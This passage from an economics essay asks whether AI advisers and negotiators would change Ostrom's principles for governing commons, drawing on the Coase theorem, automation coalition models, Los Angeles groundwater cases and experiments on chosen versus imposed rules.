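### A deal among firms that automate

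The same difficulty appears in a recent model of automation. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) assume that firms save money by replacing workers with AI, but that laid-off workers then spend less on what all the firms sell. Each of N equal firms keeps the whole saving from its own layoffs but bears only 1/N of the lost sales, so they all automate more than is good for their joint profits, much as herders overgraze a shared meadow.

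Bargaining among the N firms eliminates the excess automation only if every firm joins. A coalition of M firms that automates at the rate best for the coalition takes account of only M/N of the damage. Giving each worker an AI agent to bargain for severance pay does not solve the problem either, because much of the harm from a layoff falls on rival firms, which are not party to those talks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the fundamental obstacle is "incentive compatibility, not transaction costs", and recommend a tax on automation.

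That conclusion mixes two kinds of obstacle. They give four reasons why a coalition of all the firms would not form. First, members would break an unenforced agreement. Second, firms cannot observe or verify how much their rivals automate. Free enforcement and accurate monitoring would remove both obstacles. Third, the damage each firm does is spread over too many others to motivate any single negotiation, though cheap AI negotiators might overcome this too. Fourth, automation is hard to reverse, so punishment comes too late to undo a breach. This would matter much less if an enforceable contract prevented the breach.

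But their model contains a stronger reason, which holds even with all of these improvements. The figures below apply the model's profit formula to seven firms, using the paper's illustrative values. They show how much more a firm earns than if nobody automated, as a percentage of the wage for each job.

| What the firms do | Gain to a firm in the deal | Gain to a firm outside it |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | – | 1.6% |
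| Six firms make a deal | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| All seven make a deal | 6.1% | – |

A firm that expects the other six to go ahead earns 9.1 per cent by staying out and 6.1 per cent by joining. The six can't credibly threaten to abandon the deal, because they earn more with it than without it. So even if a machine enforced every contract perfectly, at least one firm would prefer not to sign. The model also allows for laid-off workers moving to better-paid jobs, in which case firms would automate too little, but the argument about staying out doesn't depend on how likely the job losses are.

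### When no division of the gains is stable

Bargaining can also fail when everyone takes part. Medema describes an example by the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen in which two factories, A and B, have the right to pollute and harm a third firm, C. The three firms can earn the most, $40,000, by cooperating. But A and B could earn $15,000 as a pair, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. A division of the $40,000 is stable only if no pair can do better by leaving. The three pairs' earnings add up to $82,000, which counts each firm twice, so the firms would need at least $41,000 between them. Whatever division they agree on, some pair can gain by leaving. Game theorists say that the core, the set of divisions no group would want to leave, is empty.

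Free bargaining makes this worse, because the firms can keep breaking agreements without losing anything. Coase replied that they would eventually see the advantage of staying together, or would sign contracts with penalties for leaving. Later work narrowed the problem, since the cycle in this example depends on A and B gaining from a merger. Medema reports one estimate that the Coase theorem would still hold five times out of six if all payoffs were equally likely.

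A superintelligence that knew all the figures could prove that no stable division existed, but somebody would still have to make one agreement final. The three firms reach the best outcome if C holds the right to clean air, so the starting rights also matter. Two upstream farmers and one downstream farmer could face the same problem on a canal, and a clear rule about who owns the water might prevent it.

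### Is every failure a transaction cost?

A defender of Coase can reply that a world with hidden values or free riders still has transaction costs. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, for example, treats asymmetric information as a fundamental transaction cost. Medema goes further with a version of the theorem in which zero transaction costs mean that all rights are complete and everyone knows everything relevant about everyone else.

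Critics object that this makes the theorem true by definition. If transaction costs are whatever prevents efficient deals, people without transaction costs will make efficient deals. If the term covers only the time and trouble of negotiating, the theorem is false, as the example of the two herders with hidden values shows. Lü (2025) reaches a similar result with formal logic in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, finding that some readings of the theorem are false and one is provable if exchanges are "ideal". Medema replies that every provable theorem is a tautology in this sense, and that the Coase theorem is still a useful benchmark for finding out what goes wrong in real bargains.

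The broad definition is reasonable for hidden values, since information is costly to obtain and a machine that obtained it would make the herders' trade efficient. It works less well for people who stay out of the talks. Medema reports that some economists call free riding a "voluntary transaction cost" and trace it to costly information. But a household that stays out spends nothing and conceals nothing. If its absence counts as a transaction cost, the theorem applies only to people who have already agreed to take part. The label fits the empty core even less well, since the firms keep breaking their agreements precisely because new ones are free.

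This matters for the argument from superintelligence, which depends on a machine removing transaction costs. AI agents could plausibly negotiate and draft contracts for almost nothing, but if removing transaction costs means only that, the villagers may still go without their weir. If it means removing everything that prevents an efficient deal, the machine must also learn people's private values, make them contribute and decide when an agreement is final. A machine with those powers would look more like a government than a set of personal advocates.

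### Who starts with which rights

Even if bargaining worked perfectly, people would need something to bargain with. Suppose a meadow can feed 60 cows. Each cow earns 10 for a household with enough hay to feed her through the winter, and nothing for a household without it. One household has hay for 40 cows, another has hay for 20, and a third has no land and no hay. Grazing rights sell for 5 each.

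| Starting rights | Income of the large farm | Income of the small farm | Income of the landless household |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to winter hay | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| 20 for each household | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| All 60 for the large farm | 500 | 100 | 0 |

In every row, the large farm ends up grazing 40 cows and the small one 20, and the three households earn 600 between them. The rows are equally efficient, but the landless household has a very good reason to prefer the second. Törbel's rule, which limited each household to the cows it could feed over the winter, is closest to the first row and favoured villagers who owned more land.

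Krier recognises this. He writes that the choice of starting rights decides who ends up richer and is "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He adds that it can change how people use a resource. A poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs cash now, even if keeping it would have served him better. People also tend to demand more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it. *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston, 2013) examines how the starting rights affect whether bargaining reaches an efficient result.

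The fair-shares part of principle 2 would therefore still have a purpose if contracts were free. Users have to decide what each household may take and must contribute before their agents can trade anything. The agents could renegotiate the shares every morning, but each household would bargain from what it held the night before.

Principle 1 is needed for a similar reason. Somebody has to decide who holds rights, because a person without a right has nothing to sell. The list of right-holders also has to be closed. If any newcomer could claim a right to graze, herders from the next valley could bring their cows over the pass just to be paid to take them home. Medema discusses this kind of extortion as one of the oldest objections to Coase, and answers it by assuming that rights are complete and that outsiders cannot become right-holders. Lower transaction costs would make such threats easier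 to deliver, so a clear boundary could become more valuable.

If the users bargained over the list of who holds which rights, the main thing anyone could offer would be not to use force or spoil the resource, so the strongest would get the best terms. Krier would start from the rights that centuries of law have already established and let democratic politics revise them. That is sensible for homeowners in London, but villagers who use a forest by custom, without legal title, might have no rights for their agents to sell.

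## Local knowledge, fitted rules and nested levels

A government could write a separate rule for every meadow and canal so that users wouldn't have to bargain. Governments have seldom known enough to do this well. Much of the case for principle 2, rules that fit local conditions, rests on that lack of knowledge, as does part of the case for nested levels under principle 8. Both cases look weaker if a machine can learn what the users know.

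### What people on the spot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek used this kind of ignorance to argue against running a whole economy from one office. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) separates scientific knowledge, which a committee of experts might master, from knowledge of particular times and places, of which each person holds a little. A shipper knows of a steamer about to sail half empty, much as a herder might know which corner of a meadow is too wet for cattle in June. Hayek argues that such facts can't reach a planner as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter a great deal. The facts also keep changing. He concludes that the planner has to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

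That man also needs to know how his choices affect people elsewhere. In a market, he can learn this from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to find out why it is scarce. Grass on a shared meadow usually has no price, so the village relies on rules to make each herder take account of his neighbours.

Hayek's conclusion depends on whether it is easier to gather all knowledge in one place or to give individuals the extra facts they need. Central planning would make better use of knowledge if gathering it were easier, but Hayek thought gathering it all was impossible. A machine that makes knowledge easier to move could make that gathering possible, but it could also bring more knowledge to individuals.

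Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, applies a similar argument to the commons. Fishers notice when their catch contains smaller fish or different species, and irrigators can see from their fields whether a rotation lets most of them grow the crops they prefer. People who have lived off a resource for a long time therefore tend to understand it well, and Ostrom expects them to write better rules for it than any general code would contain. But she also notes that local users may lack scientific information, or cling to an old rule because an experiment could go badly wrong.

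Field studies mostly support the value of fitted rules. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), an early version of the review of Ostrom's principles, covered 112 studies. It counted 45 cases that supported the link between success and rules that fit local conditions, and 3 that did not. Those counts may overstate the support, because a researcher who knows that a rule worked is more likely to judge that it fitted local conditions.

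In Dhulikhel, Nepal, the municipality banned all harvesting in a forest that could have supported some use. Villagers had always collected leaf litter and fallen twigs there, so few obeyed the ban, and the forest came under heavy pressure. In Peru's Palcazu valley, a forestry cooperative set up by donors collapsed. Its groups did not match the existing communities, and its pursuit of profit clashed with local customs of gift-giving. A well-informed adviser could have warned the municipality and the donors if they had asked.

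### Neighbouring canals with different rules

The Spanish irrigation communities in Ostrom's 1990 book are fairly close together and all short of water, yet they share it out differently.

| | Who holds the right to water | How much a farmer gets | What he can't be sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia | Whoever owns the land | What his crops need, without waste | When his turn will come |
| Murcia and Orihuela | Whoever owns the land | Whatever flows in a fixed period | How much will flow |
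| Alicante | Holders of rights they can sell or rent separately from the land | As many minutes as he has rights to or has bought | What extra minutes will cost |

Alicante's river drains only a small area, and its farmers took the initiative in building a dam there in 1594. Stored water makes an auction practical, because a farmer who can check the reservoir's level knows roughly how much water an hour will bring him. On a river without storage, he might get a flood or a trickle. The irrigation community issues paper claims to water for periods ranging from an hour down to 20 seconds. Farmers trade these among themselves, and on Sunday mornings the community auctions the hours that it owns or that nobody has claimed. It also posts the water level, the names of everyone who received water in the last round and the prices they paid.

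Valencia makes it less clear that these rules follow from local facts. After a large dam began to regulate Valencia's river in 1951, the farmers still took turns and kept the water tied to the land. Arthur Maass and Raymond Anderson, whose research Ostrom uses, compared how efficiently farmers in the different systems used their other resources, leaving aside the costs of water and administration. Among the Spanish systems, they found Alicante the most efficient and Valencia the least.

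A planner who cared only about efficiency might therefore have given Valencia an auction. The farmers may have kept the old system out of habit, but they may also have had a good reason to prefer it. In a severe drought, Valencia's officials give priority to the crops that most need water. When water is short in Alicante, its price rises, which favours farmers who can pay. A planner could know everything about the river and still not know which system is better.

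Efficiency was also a poor guide for nine irrigation associations in the Philippines, or *zanjeras*, which share a dam of bamboo, leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys the dam at least once in most years, and the members rebuild it by hand. Robert Siy found that the associations could grow more by sending extra water to the lower fields, with no loss to the upper ones. But each association's share of the water roughly matched its share of the labour and materials, so those who got more water would have owed more work, which they might not have been able to supply. When Siy asked members about their main irrigation problems, nobody complained about how the associations shared the water. A central planner could also have taken the labour into account, but only by treating the farmers' idea of a fair exchange as one of the facts the rule had to fit.

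### When the centre can fit a rule to each place

The standard argument for local choice is the economist Wallace Oates's decentralization theorem, from 1972. It applies when a central government can't provide a service more cheaply than the districts can, and one district's choice doesn't affect the others. Letting each district have the level of service that suits it best is then at least as good as imposing any single level on all of them, and usually better.

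Suppose two villages each have their own meadow. On the upper meadow, a herd of n cows earns n × (40 − n), so the best herd is 20 cows, which earn 400. On the lower meadow, n cows earn n × (80 − n), so the best herd is 40 cows, which earn 1,600. If the government must set one limit for both, the best limit is 30. The upper meadow then earns 300 and the lower one 1,500, for a total of 1,800, which is 200 less than the villages would earn by choosing for themselves.

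Now suppose that the upper herd fouls a stream, and that each of its cows costs the lower village 10.

| Who sets the limits | Total earnings with a clean stream | Total earnings if the upper herd fouls the stream |
|---|---|---|
| The centre, with one limit for both meadows | 1,800 | 1,512 |
| Each village, for its own meadow | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| The centre, with a limit for each meadow | 2,000 | 1,825 |

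When the stream is clean, a centre that can set separate limits does exactly as well as the villages, so local choice no longer has an advantage. The centre does better if the stream is dirty, because it cuts the upper herd to 15 cows, while the upper village ignores the damage downstream and keeps 20. The villages could match this result by making a deal, since the upper village would lose 25 by giving up five cows and the lower one would gain 50.

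Oates's theorem is therefore an argument against uniform rules. It supports local choice only if something, such as ignorance, prevents the centre from varying its rules. With a clean stream, a centre that sets separate limits but misjudges each by 10 cows loses 200, the same as with a uniform limit. Better information would remove that loss, but it would not help a centre that had a legal duty to treat all villages alike.

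### Which way the knowledge moves

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, predict that powerful AI will shift control towards the centre. Their model has a headquarters and local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the people who run its cafés. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so it matters who owns each café. A manager who owns hers has more reason to learn what her neighbourhood likes, because she can keep trading even if she falls out with the chain. But a headquarters that owns all the cafés can coordinate them better.

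If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the model favours local ownership, as Hayek would expect. AI changes this in two ways. It turns what people know from experience into data and models that headquarters can own, and it enables headquarters to process much more information at once. In the version with N similar managers, central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

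Here K is the number of cafés headquarters can handle, λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on extra effort, and α is the return on a manager's effort when she works alone, as a fraction of the return when she works with headquarters.

Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can handle five of them, coordination has to multiply returns by about 2.5 to guarantee that central ownership does better. If it can handle all ten, a factor of about 1.24 is enough.

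This reasoning would apply most strongly to a commons like a canal, where one farmer's water depends on what everyone upstream takes and nobody can do much alone. It would apply least to meadows that do not affect one another. But the model measures success by the parties' total earnings, and Valencia's farmers may care about other things.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields Cookies as an early sign of centralization in business. In the 1980s, its headquarters used software to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. They also describe conditions that still favour local decisions. AI may handle rare situations or unusual tastes badly. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for Earth. Even machines can't write contracts for every contingency, and laws or public preferences may keep people in charge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect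 such cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

Delay will rarely matter on a meadow, because grass grows slowly. Rare situations matter more, because a commons that lasts for centuries will go through some droughts and floods unlike any on record.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from the centre to local decision-makers. The headquarters of a restaurant chain knows a lot about marketing and supply, while its local branches often follow a manual. With AI, an independent restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as the chain and would no longer need it. Goldfarb adds that this depends on many people having access to the technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move outwards, but argue that the centre would still have the advantage where local decisions strongly affect one another.

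The same technology could give villagers a hydrologist's knowledge or give a ministry the villagers' knowledge. It would remove a weakness of central control, but it would just as surely remove one that Ostrom sees in local control, the lack of scientific information.

### How better data helped the pumpers of Los Angeles

In the groundwater basins under Los Angeles, which Ostrom studied from about 1960, better information helped the users to govern themselves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's reasoning would instead suggest central control, because groundwater basins are highly interdependent.

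California's water law had encouraged water users to race each other to pump. Landowners above a basin shared the first claim to its water. Cities and companies that pumped water for use elsewhere could claim any surplus, with priority going to whoever started earlier. But someone who openly took more than the surplus for five years could gain a right that outranked the landowners'. Since nobody knew whether there was a surplus, lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend their pumping later.

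In 1937 the city of Pasadena, the largest user of the Raymond Basin, sued the other pumpers. The court asked a state agency to survey the basin, which took until 1943 and cost about $53,000. The survey found that the pumpers were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year, but the basin could safely supply only 21,900. (An acre-foot is enough to cover an acre one foot deep.) Within six months, all but two of the 32 parties had signed a settlement of their own that cut everyone's pumping by the same proportion.

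Ostrom uses round numbers to show why this appealed to them. In her example, landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet and the others 18,000, and together they must cut back to 22,000. If the judge decided that there had been no surplus for years, the landowners might keep only 4,000. If the judge put the landowners first, the others might keep only 10,000. Cutting everyone by the same percentage would leave them with 8,800 and 13,200. The survey had shown how large the total cut had to be, and because of the lawsuit, a judge would divide it among them if they couldn't agree.

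Many pumpers in the coastal West Basin believed that the salt in wells near the sea was a local problem. Nine coastal cities studied the basin with the US Geological Survey and the county's flood control agency, and the 1944 report showed that the sea threatened all of it. Ostrom explains that the Geological Survey was a useful partner because it shares the cost of such studies, publishes the results and has no construction projects of its own to promote.

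The West Basin pumpers agreed to a much smaller cut than the state's engineers recommended. A later survey for the court put the safe yield at 30,000 acre-feet, and by 1952 the pumpers were taking 90,000. The state's engineers recommended cutting back to the safe yield. The pumpers asked their own engineers how much they could give up without serious economic harm, and were told 25 to 30 per cent. They agreed to cut by roughly that much, but the agreement would bind those who signed only once the holders of 80 per cent of the rights had joined. They then looked for ways to put more water into the basin.

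A survey alone might have made the race to pump worse, because a pumper who learns that a basin is running out has a reason to take his share before others do. The court mattered at least as much as the data, especially for holdouts such as the city of Hawthorne, which refused to sign and eventually had to obey the judgment. The users were mostly cities and companies with their own engineers and lawyers. A poor village with the same survey and no court might have achieved much less.

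### Facts that nobody has yet

Gathering what users know would not be enough if some of the relevant knowledge doesn't exist yet. The West Basin pumpers hoped to hold back the sea by injecting fresh water into a line of wells along the coast, and engineers had to build a trial section to find out whether this would work. The pumpers also hoped to use treated sewage for the barrier, but experiments showed that this was not technically feasible at the time. A superintelligence could predict more of these results. It would have more trouble predicting how people will respond to an untried rule. This is a reason to run experiments, but a central authority can run them too.

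A centre that relies on users' reports also gives them a reason to mislead it. In the dirty stream example, the upper village wants 20 cows but the centre allows it 15. If the village can persuade the centre that its meadow is best suited to 25 cows, the centre will subtract 5 for the damage and allow 20. Sensors could expose a lie about the grass, but they would be less useful if the village exaggerated how much its people valued their cows. The same problem prevented some worthwhile trades between herders.

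Even people who answer truthfully may later change their minds. The West Basin pumpers at first planned to set up their own public district to pay for replenishing the basin. After long talks with their neighbours in the Central Basin, they agreed to a joint district instead. A machine that surveyed them at the beginning would have recorded a preference they later gave up.

The change came partly because the pumpers had learned that they would have to buy expensive imported water for the barrier, which a good adviser could have told them on the first day. But they also needed assurances that their larger neighbour would not dominate the district, and they got those through the talks. A machine might have predicted that the two groups would agree, but the pumpers would still have needed their neighbours to make the promises.

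### Several levels with one adviser

Ostrom favours what she calls polycentric governance, in which people organise several authorities at different scales, each with considerable freedom to make its own rules. The review by Cox and colleagues found relatively weak evidence for nested levels, but some reasons for having several levels do not depend on who has what knowledge.

Separate groups can try different things and learn from each other. The West Basin case took 18 years, including appeals, and cost an estimated $3 million. The Central Basin's pumpers watched it closely. They hired a private firm to survey their basin and worked out the general form of a settlement before they went to court. They had a final judgment within four years, for about $450,000.

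A very capable adviser would reduce the need for such trials, because it could warn a basin's users about mistakes before they made them. A central authority could also learn faster than independent groups by choosing which rules to compare. But it would be experimenting on people who had not chosen to take the risk.

Separate groups also reduce the risk that a whole region makes the same mistake. Suppose that each of ten villages has a 10 per cent chance of adopting a rule that ruins its commons, and that their mistakes are independent. On average one village fails, and the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all follow an adviser that is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but gives all of them the same ruinous advice when it is, the chance that all ten fail rises to 1 per cent.

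| What the villages do | Average number that fail | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| All ten decide for themselves | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| All ten follow the adviser | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| Nine follow it and one decides for itself | 0.19 | 1 in 1,000 |

For most purposes, following the adviser is clearly better. The villages should refuse only if losing all ten commons at once would be more than ten times as bad as losing ten at separate times. That could be true if the commons hold the last stock of a fish, or if a ruined village depends on its neighbours for food while it recovers. Even then, letting one village go its own way would do less harm than having all of them ignore good advice.

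People already make the same mistake in many places, even without machines. Ostrom complains that donors and governments promote a single blueprint for every problem, and that supporters of community control have done so too. The World Bank's spending on "community driven" projects rose from $325 million in 1996 to more than $2 billion in 2003, although evaluators had found serious weaknesses. In one evaluation, the projects had built schools but supplied few books and done little for children's learning. Ten villages that copy the same manual already tend to make the same mistakes, so a common adviser may add less risk than the table suggests.

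Nested levels can also provide a backup, because a federation of villages may catch an error that one village has missed. This works only if the federation judges the matter separately. If both ask the same system the same question, the second answer is hardly a check on the first. It would be better to consult a system that someone else built differently, or to let users compare the advice with what they see. A fisher who sees his catch shrinking has evidence that the limit is wrong, whatever the system predicted. But he may stop looking, or never learn what to look for, if nobody expects him to make decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have a similar concern about whole economies, where centralization could weaken people's incentive to invest in their own skills.

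Backup matters for services as well as advice. When the supplier of imported water announced a large price rise in 1966, the joint district in Los Angeles arranged to buy treated sewage, by then a workable source, from another public agency. By 1987 that water cost the district about $8 per acre-foot, compared with $153 for imported water. The district saved money because it had a second supplier, which better information about the first could not have provided.

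The remaining reason for several levels is to match each decision to the people it affects. The Philippine associations rebuild the dam together because all of them need it, but each runs its own finances. If the farmers on one side canal want to clean it on a Tuesday, farmers on the other canals have no reason to vote on the date. Free information can show more precisely whom a decision affects. It may reveal that a group is too small, as the West Basin group was when its pumpers cut back and water began to flow underground towards the Central Basin, where others were still pumping heavily.

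That discovery was a strong argument for one district covering both basins, but it did not settle how the two should share power. The West Basin had fewer people and less taxable property, and its pumpers feared that voters in the larger basin would control their taxes and stop paying for the barrier on their coast. The chairman of their committee suggested drawing the district's five electoral divisions so that each contained land from both basins, but a geological survey could not determine whether that divided the votes fairly.

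## Who makes the rules: experiments and arguments on participation

The West Basin pumpers feared that a larger neighbour would write their rules for them. Principle 3 gives most users a part in changing their rules, and principle 7 protects that right from governments that want to write the rules themselves. People may obey a rule more willingly because they chose it, or they may choose rules that are easier to obey. To separate these explanations, researchers have to compare people who face the same rule and penalties but only some of whom helped choose the rule.

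### Talk, fines and fines the group chose

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied the question in laboratory experiments. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes's 1651 claim that covenants without the sword are only words. In *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, Ostrom (2002) describes the games and summarises the results.

In the main version, each of eight players receives 25 tokens a round to divide between a shared resource and an activity with a fixed return. The group earns most if it puts a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource. Players who think only of their own earnings would put in 8 each, or 64 in all, and the group would earn 39 per cent of the maximum.

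In some games the players could talk face to face, but nobody enforced their agreements. In others, a player could pay a fee to have another player fined. The experimenters either imposed this system of fines or let the players talk and then vote on whether to have it.

| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain, before fees and fines | Share after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
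| Fine one another under an imposed system | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once and fine under an imposed system | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote for a system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who could fine but not talk fined one another so much that they ended up worse off than with no fines. They mostly fined heavy users of the resource, but they also seem to have taken revenge on players they suspected of fining them.

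In the last two rows, groups that chose the system did 23 percentage points better than groups that had it imposed, but 15 of those points come from losing less to fees and fines (3 points rather than 18). If fining cost nothing and the fines went into a common fund, the gap would shrink to 8 points, assuming that the players behaved as before. Choosing the system may not explain the whole gap either, because the last row covers only groups that voted in favour, and their members may have been more cooperative to begin with.

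Talking did more than help the players find the best plan. In 1995, Moir told players of a similar game exactly which joint plan would earn the group the most. This changed their behaviour only in the next round. Advice from a machine on how many cows herders should graze might do no better if the number were not enforced.

### A weakly enforced rule in Colombia

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, tested an outside rule on people who depend on a commons for their living. In 1998 they ran a game with 112 villagers in three rural areas of Colombia, in 14 groups of eight. Each player decided how many months a year to spend collecting firewood, from zero to eight. Collecting wood earned the player points but caused soil erosion that dirtied everyone's water. The group did best if each player collected for one month. Purely selfish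 players would settle at six months each and earn about a quarter as much.

At first, the villagers spent about 4.4 months collecting, well below what purely selfish players would choose. After at least eight rounds, five groups received a rule that limited collecting to one month. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round, and an offender lost 100 points for every month over the limit. The other nine groups got no rule but could talk for three minutes between rounds.

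The rule worked briefly. Players cut their collecting to under two months in the first round, but they were back to 4.1 months by the last three rounds, when they earned 366 points a round, compared with 403 just before the rule began. The groups that could talk collected for an average of 3.5 months and raised their earnings from 370 points to 471.

By the end, players in four of the five regulated groups were making almost exactly the choices that would maximise their own earnings. Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the rule crowded out their concern for one another. Before the rule, players had held back partly for the group's sake. Afterwards they seem to have gambled on not being inspected, with the odds in their favour. The fifth group kept cooperating and earned 641 points a round out of a possible 645, so an outside rule does not always have this effect.

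Better enforcement would have removed the problem. Under the game's payoff formula, an extra month beyond the limit never earns a player more than about 50 points, so if inspectors had caught every offence, the same 100-point fine would have made obeying the limit everyone's best choice. Each villager could then have earned 645 points a round, far more than villagers in the groups that talked. This result depends on the experimenters having set the limit at exactly the right level, which a distant ministry might not manage. The experiment also compares an outside rule with conversation, so it can't show what would have happened if the villagers had chosen the same limit themselves.

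Outside incentives do not always crowd out cooperation. *In-kind Conservation Payments Crowd in Environmental Values*, a randomised trial in Bolivia, found that payments strengthened environmental values rather than displacing them. In an experiment with 676 Colombian farmers, people conserved no less after temporary payments stopped than they had before. The effect of penalties may depend on how much people already trust one another. The economist Björn Vollan found in 2008 that penalties reduced cooperation among Namibian groups with high trust but increased it among South African groups with low trust, especially when they had voted unanimously for the penalties.

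### Separating the vote from the voters

In 2000 the economist Pranab Bardhan reported that farmers were less likely to break irrigation rules they had written themselves. But farmers who manage to write their own rules may be unusually cooperative people who would have obeyed rules written by anyone.

In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) put 276 students into groups of four, who played a game in changing pairs. Two players who both cooperated got 50 points each, and two who both defected got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator got 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to impose a 12-point fine on anyone who defected against a cooperator. A computer then decided at random whether to count the votes or choose for the group, and the players learned which had happened. The researchers could therefore compare people who had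 voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the vote or the computer had decided on it.

| Share who cooperated in the next round, with the fine in force | The group chose the fine | The computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Players who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |

Overall, 72 per cent of players cooperated in groups that had voted to adopt the fine, and 17.5 per cent in groups that had voted to reject it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 4 of the roughly 55 percentage points between them to differences between the players in the two sets of groups, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group having chosen it.

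A player whose group votes for the fine also learns that others in the group want to cooperate, which could explain the effect by itself. The researchers therefore ran the game again with 148 more students and told them something about how their group had voted. Among supporters of the fine who knew that at least two of the four had voted for it, 62.5 per cent cooperated when the computer imposed it. That is much closer to 58 per cent than to 82, so knowing about the votes seems to explain only about a fifth of the effect. The evidence is weaker for whole groups. Groups that had split two against two cooperated in 52 per cent of later choices under a chosen fine and 44 per cent under an imposed one, a difference that could be due to chance.

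The fine was also quite small. Even with it, a player did better by cooperating only if he was at least 94 per cent sure that his partner would cooperate too. Choosing the fine together may have given players that confidence. If the fine had been 31 points for every defection, cooperation would have been the better choice whatever the partner did, and a vote could have done very little to increase it.

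*The Democracy Effect* provides some support for this explanation. It confirms the original result with a different statistical method, but finds no effect of voting in a new experiment where people's pay for a task did not depend on anyone else's effort. Perhaps choosing a rule together matters mainly when people have to guess what others will do. They would have much less to guess about if monitoring were accurate and penalties were certain.

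People may also be happy to give up punishing one another. In *State or Nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) let groups vote on whether to punish one another informally or use a formal scheme whose terms they set themselves. The formal schemes were popular and efficient when they had no up-front cost. If enforcement were free, users might gladly leave it to a machine but still want to decide which rules it enforced.

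People who vote on their own rules would not always decide well. Nearly half of the players in the 2010 experiment voted against a fine that could have made them all better off. In a review of such experiments, Dal Bó presents evidence that support for efficient rules may depend on whether voters understand their situation. A machine could explain the situation and leave the voting to them.

### What the losers of a vote do

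An experiment at Indiana University in 2012 varied both who chose the rule and whether anyone could enforce it. In groups of four, 160 students collected tokens on a shared screen, where new tokens appeared faster if the players left more of the existing ones in place. Half the groups voted for a rule, such as collecting nothing for the first minute or dividing the field into four. Each of the other groups was given a rule that one of the voting groups had chosen. In half the groups of each type, a player could give up one token to take two from another player. After three rounds the experimenters removed that power, and the groups played three more rounds.

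Groups that had voted on their rule and could punish did best, and they kept cooperating after they lost the power to punish. Groups that could punish under an imposed rule did worst. After losing that power, they stripped the field in about 125 seconds of a four-minute round, while the other groups took about 210 seconds.

Without punishment, a rule chosen by vote worked no better than an imposed one. In 19 of the 20 groups that voted, the winning rule had the support of only two of the four players. Players who had wanted something else tended to ignore the rule when nobody could punish them, as losing voters also did in an experiment published by Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran in 2010. When the other players could punish them, the losers obeyed long enough to see the rule work, and some came to accept it.

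The vote achieved little without enforcement, which is a point in enforcement's favour. When the researchers asked players about the rule, feeling secure and expecting to earn more explained much more of their acceptance than whether the rule matched their values. A good enforcer could provide security and earnings under a rule that nobody had voted for.

But if so, it is puzzling that groups with an imposed rule did so badly even while they could punish. There were only ten groups of each type, so chance may have played a part. The players also had to do the punishing themselves, and they rarely did. None of these experiments included a sensor that penalised every breach, which would have been a very different form of enforcement.

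People sometimes accept rules they had no part in writing if they trust whoever wrote them. Jenny, Fuentes and Mosler (2006) found this in a Cuban community that shared a solar power system, where people followed the rules because they trusted the mayor, who was an electrician. Villagers might accept rules from a machine with a long record of good advice for the same reason.

### Sixteen thousand days of work

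Robert Siy studied the nine Philippine irrigation associations that make up the Bacarra-Vintar federation, on the island of Luzon. Their members did not complain about a less productive way of sharing water. They also have to rebuild their 100-metre dam, which takes several hundred people about a week, and in some years they do it three or four times. They work from boats in fast water, pounding in poles and weaving mats around the poles.

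Members supplied about 16,000 days of unpaid labour in a year, or roughly 39 days for each working member, and turned up for about 94 per cent of the days they owed. Ostrom writes that they see the water as divided by "formulas that they have themselves devised". She contrasts this with irrigation systems that outside experts designed for technical efficiency without consulting the farmers. Those systems often fell short of the intended efficiency, and the farmers often failed to organise well enough to share the water and maintain the canals.

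Ostrom objects to Siy's description of the labour as voluntary, because members who missed a day owed a fine. Members of five of the associations paid these fines in full, and only one association had serious trouble collecting them. Members also had a strong material reason to work. Many of the associations began when landless farmers offered to build an irrigation system on a landowner's dry fields in return for the long-term right to farm part of them. Each member received a plot in every section of the land, so that all had some fields near the head of the canal and some near the end. Other landless families were competing fiercely for places, so 39 days of work might have been worthwhile to members no matter who had written the rules.

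Ostrom warns against overestimating how much helping to make a rule leads people to follow it. People often agree to a rule and then break it when they are tempted. Most of the people who followed the rules of the oldest commons she studied were born after those rules were agreed.

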